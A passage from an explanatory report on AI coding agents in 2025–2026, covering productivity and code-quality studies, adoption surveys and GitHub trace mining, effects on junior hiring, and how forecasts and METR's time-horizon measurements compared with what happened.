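Each reviewer soon had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months, automated tools reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or fix merged changes more often than before. Either the automated reviews were good enough, or the problems they missed had not yet been found.

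Few companies have removed people from review. At the median company in Jellyfish's August 2026 data, which covers more than 1,300 companies, AI alone reviewed only 0.7% of merged pull requests. Among the leading users of AI-only review, shares started at about 3.5%. Because people still look at nearly every pull request, review remains a bottleneck, but a quick approval without comment may not add much safety.

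Gains at other companies have been more modest than a doubling. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who work at Microsoft, studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. Engineers who started using Claude Code or Copilot's terminal agent in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study, so it wasn't just due to the excitement of a new tool.

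Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the introduction of Cursor's agent. According to Plushcap's summary, organisations merged 39% more pull requests afterwards. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports that Sarkar found no decline in his measures of quality, such as how often developers had to undo a change.

Sarkar also found that developers one standard deviation above average in experience, or more experienced than roughly five in six colleagues, had a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* connects this with planning, since experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan before any code. Newer staff had seemed to gain more from completion tools, if anyone did. With agents, knowing what to ask for and how to judge the result may matter more than typing speed. But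 senior developers might also accept more code because they give agents easier work, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure how much time they save.

### Complex code and lost understanding

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that code gradually became harder to work with in 806 open-source projects that had started using Cursor. This kind of decline is harder to measure than faults that force developers to undo a change. They found the projects by searching GitHub for the files in which developers give Cursor instructions, and took the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. They compared each project with similar ones that showed no sign of using Cursor, and followed both groups until August 2025.

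In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected without it. Two months later, the gain had disappeared. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines of code rose by 29% and commits by a statistically insignificant 3%. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. Further analysis suggested that these increases slowed later work, so the fast first month may have made later months slower.

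The evidence that the increase in complexity lasted is stronger than the evidence for why the increase in speed faded. A Cursor file shows that somebody tried the program, but not that anyone still used it three months later. Some projects may have slowed down because people lost interest. Half of the projects had at most three contributors, so the results may not apply to companies with formal code review. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new or did not yet exist.

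Developers can also lose track of how their own program works. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a randomised experiment published in July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half got an agent that edited their code. The others got a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own program and added new features without the agent.

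Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on the questions. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started with a better program, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that. Students who pasted in requests and accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.

The exercise was short, the agent ran on the ageing GPT-4.1, and the students didn't know that questions would follow. Professionals who expect to maintain a program might take more care. Still, the study shows how a tool can save time on one task but make the next one harder. A trial that measures only the time taken to finish the first task would miss this effect.

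### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different tools at different times. METR's first trial used models from early 2025, while the Microsoft study covered agents with another year of development. But better models can't explain all of the disagreement. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the gain for AI users did not clearly grow after any of three major model releases, perhaps because developers took time to switch to the new models.

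The studies also differ in what they compare and whom they count. METR's developers had to give up all generative AI for half their tasks. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is what terminal agents added. Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a company that had bought AI tools, including people who never opened them. Demirer and colleagues counted only developers who had chosen to use the tools, which is one reason they found much larger effects.

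The results also depend on the type of task. Giving every developer the same assignment allows a clean comparison, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that such experiments don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. A small new website is close to the best case for an agent, and a subtle change to a ten-year-old project is close to the worst.

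Time per task and output can move in different directions, even for the same person. A developer who needs one hour for a task by hand might use agents to start three such tasks at once and finish them all after two hours. Each task has taken twice as long, but she has completed three in the time that two used to take. A study that timed each task from start to finish would report a slowdown, while one that counted pull requests would report a 50% gain. If AI instead saves her an hour and she spends it in meetings or goes home early, her tasks take less time but her output doesn't rise. Usage figures are an even less direct measure of output. Melas-Kyriazi, writing for Cursor about a later study with Sarkar, reports that messages per user rose by 44% between July 2025 and March 2026, which could mean that people were doing more work or just asking for more.

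None of these measures shows whether the extra software is worth having. Demirer and colleagues came closest to finding out, by counting new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of them had almost no users. These apps may be poor products, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. The count also leaves out programs that companies write for their own use and tools that people build only for themselves.

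## 2025 to 2026: how many developers use agents and what their work has become

Very few developers used coding agents in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 most professional developers used one every week. Estimates vary a lot, mainly because researchers count different people and define "agent" differently.

### Few users in 2024, a majority by 2026

Stack Overflow's annual survey first asked about agents in 2025, so it doesn't show how common they were in 2024. *Getting ready for 2026 results* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that the share of respondents who used AI tools for development rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, but these figures cover any AI tool, not just agents.

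In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 31% of almost 32,000 respondents said they used agents at work, including 14% who did so daily, while 38% had no plans to start. The share using coding agents is probably lower than 31%, because some respondents likely counted chatbots as agents. When Stack Overflow asked people who used or built agents which ready-made "agents, copilots or assistants" they had tried, 82% chose ChatGPT and only 41% chose Claude Code.

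Public code also shows little use in 2024. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub projects for traces of agents. They included 2024 in their early searches but dropped it after finding adoption "extremely limited". The main exception among the large organisations they examined was Microsoft, which sells Copilot and was already using agents in January 2025.

In April 2026 Stack Overflow repeated its question about agents in a survey of 1,100 people. It found that 59% used agents at work and 37% did so daily (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). Its full survey later that year had more than 30,000 respondents. Among those who used AI, 66% used coding agents (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026).

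These figures don't form a single trend. The 66% leaves out people who don't use AI at all, and Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow reworded its main question about AI in 2026 and stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers. The rise from 31% to 59% is the fairest comparison, although the second survey was much smaller.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including agents, found much higher use. In its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily (JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents*). The table shows how use of four tools had changed since January.

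| Tool used at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

JetBrains took more care over its sample than Stack Overflow did. It recruited most of its January respondents through Instagram adverts that didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. It then weighted the answers by region, coding experience and familiarity with JetBrains products (*Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?*).

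Still, 90% looks high. The shares JetBrains gives for seven tools, including these four, add up to 110%, and some Copilot users may only use code completion. The 90% figure can be right only if few developers use more than one of these tools, or if many use agents that JetBrains didn't list.

Stack Overflow's definition of agents may explain some of the gap between its 59% and JetBrains' 90%. In 2025 it described agents as software that can work "with minimal to no direct human intervention". A developer who approves every command might reasonably say she doesn't use one, even if she has Claude Code open all day. The executives and students in Stack Overflow's sample don't explain the gap, because the figure for full-stack developers alone was also 59%.

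### How fast Claude Code spread

JetBrains began asking developers about Claude Code soon after its launch. About 3% used it at work in April to June 2025, 18% in January 2026 and 39% in May to July 2026.

This kind of growth is easier to describe with odds, the number of users divided by the number of non-users, than with percentages, which can't keep doubling. After 39% and 78%, the next step would be 156%. If the odds double at regular intervals, the percentage follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as it nears 100%.

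JetBrains gives the months of each survey but not the days, so this calculation uses the middle of each period:

1. In mid-May 2025 the odds were 3 to 97, or 0.031.
2. In mid-June 2026 they were 39 to 61, or 0.64.
3. The odds had grown to 20.7 times their earlier level, which is about 4.4 doublings.
4. The two dates are 13 months apart, so each doubling took 3.0 months on average.

The estimated doubling time depends on when people answered the two surveys. It is 2.3 months if most answered at the end of the first survey and the start of the second, about ten months apart, and 3.7 months if most answered at the start of the first and the end of the second, 16 months apart. Rounding in the starting share has less effect, since any value from 2.5% to 3.5% gives a doubling time of 2.8 to 3.1 months.

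The share also changed unevenly over the year. JetBrains reports that the January share was 1.5 times the September 2025 share, which puts September at about 12%.

| Period (midpoints) | Change in share | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 3% to 12% | 1.9 months |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | 12% to 18% | 5.8 months |
| January to June 2026 | 18% to 39% | 3.2 months |

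Robbes and colleagues found the same pattern on GitHub across all agents. Adoption sped up after the release of Claude Code in February 2025 and again in May, slowed from September to December, and rose sharply at the start of 2026. They link the last rise to better models released at the end of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5. The autumn slowdown was probably real, since the survey and the GitHub data both show it and have different weaknesses.

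The three-month doubling time is for Claude Code, one successful product, and agents as a whole may have spread at a different rate. Some of Claude Code's new users had presumably switched from Copilot or Cursor, which both lost ground. The calculation also starts soon after launch, when a product that catches on grows quickly from almost nothing, and it counts occasional users the same as people who use Claude Code for everything.

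If the trend continued, 72% of developers would use Claude Code by mid-December 2026. Many more people would have to adopt it while Codex was growing even faster, its odds of being used having doubled about every two months. And if 90% of developers already used some agent by the summer, few were left to start using one.

### Finding agents in public code

Code completion leaves no mark on the finished code, but agents often do. Robbes and colleagues looked for four kinds of trace, covering 63 agents:

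- **Files.** Many projects contain instructions for an agent, in files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Others name these files in `.gitignore`, a list of things to leave out of the shared repository, which suggests that a developer has them on her own computer.
- **Credits in commits.** Claude Code by default adds a line that names Claude as a co-author.
- **Branch names.** A branch is a separate line of work within a repository. Copilot's agent gives its branches names that start with `copilot/`.
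- **Labels on pull requests**, such as "codex".

Searching for only one kind of trace, such as commit credits, can make a widely used agent look almost unused. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an October 2025 search for commits credited to Claude's usual email address found about 2.7 million, while the same search for Codex's address found 305. But a search for branch names found 2.1 million matches for Codex and only about 21,000 for Claude.

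The sample consisted of active projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and ten stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand. At most 2% of each group were clear false alarms, meaning the search had detected an agent where there was none.

This method misses many cases of agent use, because users can turn off the credits or commit the agent's work themselves. The researchers therefore give a low and a high estimate. In their April 2026 data, 18,768 of 127,670 older projects had agent files, and another 15,015 had no agent files but did have agent commits or pull requests. Together these are 26% of the projects.

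The high estimate is based on the search finding agent commits in only 65% of the projects with agent files. If the search also found 65% of the agent users among projects without such files, the 15,015 would represent about 23,200, and the total would be 33%. The true share of users it missed could be quite different, since people who leave no files may also be more likely to remove credits.

*Agentic Very Much!* (2026), by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, applies the same method to 12,794 projects started after 29 August 2025. Between 72% and 76% of them used agents. It is easier to start a project with an agent than to fit an agent into existing code and habits, and the newer developers of these projects had better models from the beginning.

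The new projects are an unusual group, though. To be included, each had to reach 100 commits within about seven months, which is easier with an agent, so the sample probably leaves out many small projects written by hand. Many of the included projects were tools for AI agents. One person had created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft had.

However, the estimate may miss some agent use. The median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines in older projects but 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more by hand, and suspect that agents wrote many of those commits in the new projects. Agent use in these projects may therefore be above 76%, even if it is lower among new projects in general.

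### Many projects, but heavy use in few

A single instruction file or agent commit is enough to count a project as an adopter, and most adopting projects in the early period did little more than that. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, July 2026) studied 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 popular projects from May to July 2025.

Projects averaged about 11 agent pull requests over the three months, but the median was only one or two. A few projects had hundreds, often with only one or a few people working with the agents. In 70% of the projects, fewer than a fifth of the contributors were involved in any agent pull request.

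These figures are from a year before JetBrains' latest survey, and heavy use has spread since. In the April 2026 data, agents had a visible part in more than 20% of commits in about 42% of the new projects with agent files. The figure for older projects with such files was 20%. (Both exclude projects with fewer than ten commits since adoption.)

So the question "how many developers use agents?" has several correct answers, depending on the denominator.

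| Share | Of whom or what | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Professional developers (JetBrains) | Using any agent at work at least weekly | May–July 2026 |
| 66% | AI users (Stack Overflow) | Using coding agents | 2026 survey |
| 59% | All respondents (Stack Overflow) | Using agents at work at all | April 2026 |
| 37% | All respondents (Stack Overflow) | Using agents at work daily | April 2026 |
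| 72–76% | New GitHub projects (Robbes and colleagues) | Any trace of an agent, plus an allowance for hidden use in the higher figure | April 2026 |
| 26–33% | Older GitHub projects (Robbes and colleagues) | The same | April 2026 |

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) states that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. The figure appears to be 80% of those who use AI daily, not of all respondents, judging by the company's blog post about the survey.

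### How much of the code agents write

In the same JetBrains survey of May to July 2026, developers said that, on average, agents had written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month, while they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with no AI (JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*).

The three shares add up to 112% because people chose ranges such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. Scaling them down to total 100% would put the agents' share at about 42%. Answers varied widely. About 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents, and a fifth used AI for all of their code. Developers who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported the highest agent shares, at 54% to 55%, while C and C++ programmers wrote 38% of their code entirely by hand.

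The 47% is an average over developers, which can differ a lot from the share of all code that agents write. For example, if an agent writes all 900 of one developer's lines in a month and a colleague writes 100 lines by hand, the average over the two developers is 50%, but the agent wrote 90% of the code.

*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that a separate survey of 7,258 web developers found the share of their code generated by AI had doubled from about 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including code completion. The survey's organisers warn, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that a survey about AI probably attracts people who already use it.

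AI companies report higher shares. According to SmarterX, Anthropic announced in mid-2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports, from the company's securities filing, that Claude's share had passed 90% and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

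The jump from eight times to 45 times in one quarter is so large that Anthropic may have changed what it counts. Even if it didn't, its output of finished software probably grew far less, as it did among the GitHub developers in Demirer and colleagues' study. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it makes the agent and its staff know the product better than other users do. Its figures show what is possible at a company built around agents, but JetBrains' figures are a better guide to everyone else.

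### Writing instructions for agents

As agents write more of the code, developers spend more effort explaining what they want. The professionals Huang and colleagues watched usually started a new feature with a plan. One specification that Robbes and colleagues found on GitHub is 188 lines long and covers the reasons for each main decision, the order of the steps, the tests to add and the risks.

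A specification describes one task, while a guidance file such as `AGENTS.md` applies to every task. It can include the commands for running tests and the previously unwritten knowledge that agents lacked in METR's first trial. For the online shop, the file might state that the code stores prices in cents and that anyone who changes a delivery rule must also check the invoices.

These files need upkeep. Among new GitHub projects with agent files, 35% had changed them more than 20 times and 21% had over 1,000 lines of guidance. For older projects, the figures were 15% and 12%. It is unclear how much this work helps. In the February data, the amount of guidance in a project barely correlated with agents' share of its commits. Long files may reflect careful developers, or agents that keep making mistakes.

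Splitting a task into parts also seems to help. Robbes and colleagues cite a study of 19 developers using Cursor, in which those who did this succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole task.

Developers mostly give agents ordinary programming work. In a sample of 790 commits credited to Claude Code, 36% added features, 30% fixed bugs, 11% changed documentation and 5% dealt with tests. Developers are more cautious about live systems. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot software that customers were already using.

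### Running several agents and checking their work

An agent can take many minutes to finish a task, so a developer can start a second agent while she waits. She can give each agent its own sandbox or Git worktree (a separate working folder for the same repository) so that they don't overwrite each other's changes. One agent might then correct the shop's delivery rule while the other adds a payment method. She still has to combine their changes, and if both have edited the checkout file, she may have to decide which version is right.

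Using several agents gets a lot of attention but was still unusual in spring 2026. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 69% used a single agent, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used several that overlapped or worked together. Between 77% and 85% of those with several agents used agents daily, compared with 54% of those with one.

Most people also supervised their agents closely. In the same survey, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself, and 60% prevented agents from making system changes without approval. In Raida's 2025 data, 79% of agent pull requests had one person who both reviewed the work and added commits to it. This provided some oversight, but nobody else checked that person's judgement. Review had become the bottleneck at many companies, so a second reviewer was often hard to find.

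Stack Overflow changed the possible answers to its survey question about trust in AI between 2025 and 2026, so the reported rise from 31% to 87% of respondents trusting AI output to some degree is misleading. In 2025 people rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI. In 2026 they chose the circumstances in which they trusted it, and the most common answer, chosen by 48%, was "when I can easily verify the output". A developer who trusts only what she has checked could have chosen that answer in 2026 and "somewhat distrust" in 2025.

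Developers seem to have become less worried about agents. The share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026, and the share who said the same about security and privacy fell from 56% to 44%. But developers still want to check the work themselves.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Companies may hire fewer beginners if agents do the small, well-defined tasks that beginners used to be given. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It compares jobs that AI is likely to affect with jobs it isn't, using monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

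Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. Companies adjusted mostly by employing fewer people, and pay changed little. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate tasks rather than help workers do them.

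Later reports also describe a weak job market for beginners. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update of the Stanford research still found the largest effects on entry-level jobs. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a steep fall in job adverts for new computer science graduates in New York City.

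Overall demand for software developers has recovered, however. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings rose 15% while employment among young developers fell 20%. Senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery. This pattern is more consistent with companies now wanting people who can direct and check agents than with companies needing less software.

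Other explanations are possible. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and companies that are cutting back often stop hiring beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole company, so a general hiring freeze can't explain their result. The result also held when they left out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely. But if companies had hired too many junior programmers in particular, the company-wide adjustment wouldn't remove that effect.

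The timing also makes it unlikely that coding agents caused most of the 16%. The data end in September 2025, when about 12% of developers used Claude Code and most of Stack Overflow's respondents had recently said they didn't use agents. Chatbots and completion tools had been around longer, and some employers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do soon. If agents have a large effect on junior jobs, most of it should appear in data from 2026.

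*New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that found AI was not the main cause of graduate unemployment. Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on employment at the 718 companies they followed, though a stable headcount could hide a shift from junior to senior staff.

Such a shift does appear among startups built around AI. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers from Harvard and INSEAD found these companies were smaller, had more senior staff and did 15% less entry-level hiring than other startups. But founders who build a company around AI might have preferred small, experienced teams anyway.

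The evidence is strong that young developers have had a harder time finding work. The evidence that AI is partly responsible is fairly good, mainly because of the payroll study, but nobody has yet separated the effect of agents from that of earlier tools.

### Job satisfaction and the value of experience

Developers have become less happy at work. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 33% were unhappy, 22% were happy and 45% described themselves as "complacent". The company reports that the unhappy group grew and the happy group shrank from the year before.

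It isn't clear that AI is to blame. The share of respondents in favour of using AI tools rose slightly, from 60% in 2025 to 62%. Layoffs and a difficult job market could make people unhappy whatever they think of the tools. Pressure from employers may be another cause. *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) describes developers who use AI to keep their managers happy and junior staff who fear for their long-term careers.

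The share of respondents who worked alone, for example as freelancers, rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. Stack Overflow says this is because agents let one person do the work of a team. That may be true for some of them, but people also go freelance when they lose a job and can't find another. A different mix of respondents could also explain part of the increase.

Experience still seems valuable, and experienced developers have taken up agents too. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers left more than 80% of their code to agents. The share was smaller among juniors, who more often wrote code themselves with AI help. But in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, developers with over ten years of experience were the most likely to strongly distrust AI's accuracy, at 21%, compared with 18% of early-career developers.

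These findings are compatible. A developer who can spot a bad solution quickly can delegate more, because she spends less time checking the result. She is also more likely to catch errors in code that a beginner might accept because it runs. Senior staff may also have more say over which tasks they do and which tools they use, so their lead may not come from skill alone.

Developers also learn from sources other than AI. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone for learning, and 58% combined it with technical documentation. Experienced developers still turned to the documentation first, while less experienced ones often started with AI.

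Companies want people who can judge an agent's work, and developers have usually learned to do this by writing and fixing code themselves in junior jobs. If companies hire fewer juniors, and those they do hire let agents write most of their code, there may be too few experienced developers in ten years. The student experiment by Balepur and colleagues gives some reason to worry, since students who used an agent understood their own programs less well. But beginners may learn to review and specify software by doing so from the start, and better agents may need less checking. It is too early to tell, because the first developers to start their careers with agents have only a year or two of experience.

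## What forecasters expected of AI coding and what happened

Many of the best-known predictions about AI and programming that gave specific dates come from 2025, before most developers used agents. Forecasters mostly underestimated how well models would soon do on coding tests. But the most prominent prediction of the share of the world's code AI would write was far too high, as were early forecasts of how much time AI would save.

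### Benchmark scores

Predictions of benchmark scores are the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the best scores models achieved. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the median forecast was 62% but the best model reached 82%.

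Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, were much further off. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025 and predicted a top score of 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Models reached 53% by the end of 2025, a year before his forecast's end date.

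Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Three more doublings would take a model from 4% to 32%, even though the first one looks like almost no improvement.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can therefore use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Forecasters who underestimated coding scores may therefore have been more accurate about other work.

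### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025, and whether he was right depends on whose code we count.

For programmers in general, he was wrong by a wide margin. Only about 12% of developers used Claude Code in September 2025, and web developers surveyed that year attributed about 28% of their code to AI. Even in JetBrains' survey from the summer of 2026, agents wrote only about 42% of the average developer's code, or 76% including code that developers wrote with some AI help. These are averages over developers, so AI's share of all code could be higher.

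Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that after the deadline passed, the prediction "quietly became 'at Anthropic'". Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the company's code had passed 90% by September 2026, so the prediction seems to have come true there about a year late. It also roughly fits the 22% of developers in JetBrains' survey who had agents write more than 80% of their code.

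Amodei's main error was probably overestimating how quickly developers would adopt agents, because most had not yet handed their programming to them in September 2025. He also did not predict how much faster software would be finished, since people still had to review the code.

### How METR measures time horizons

A benchmark percentage doesn't show how large a job an AI system can handle. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests measuring a task's difficulty by its length, because agents often have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, called the resulting measure a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

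METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.
2. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For other tasks, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
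3. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

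Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points give a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on 89% of attempts at ten-minute tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks.

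At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the time people need for a task, not the time the agent spends, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

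### Extending the trend

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If that continues, the horizon after m months is:

Future horizon = current horizon × 2^(m/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 91 times as long, which takes 6.5 doublings. At seven months each, models would reach month-long tasks in early 2029. At four months each, they would get there in mid-2027.

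The table extends both trends from o3 and compares them with METR's later estimates for leading models.

| Months after April 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) |
| 8 | 4.0 hours | 7.3 hours | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 10 | 4.9 hours | 10.4 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 19 | 12 hours | 49 hours | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra) |

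The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models measured earlier, using a new set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

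During 2025 the seven-month trend predicted these results better, but by 2026 the four-month trend did. Forecasters who had expected a jump in 2025 were therefore too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, with horizons that might have reached eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. He estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

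*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons later grew tenfold per year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold per year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Faisal still reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how quickly this pace made her forecast look too low. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Just over a month later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from there to about 33 hours by the end of December.

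LEAP's forecasters also underestimated growth in the 80% horizon, the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. According to Todd, most expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed about right in October.

### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

Most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. Once a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of very long tasks, so solving one more or one fewer can change the estimate a lot. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

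In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks help only if METR knows how long they take people, and timing a month-long task properly would mean paying several experts for a month each. Cotra noted that METR already had to guess human times more often for long tasks than for short ones.

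On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. The longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but they make the result depend more on estimates of how long people would take.

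Another difficulty with the open-ended tasks is that people have to judge the answers. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models did improve somewhat at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

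A forecaster can be fairly confident that time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing in 2026, but much less confident about whether the best model's horizon was 30 hours or 60.

### What a horizon means for real work

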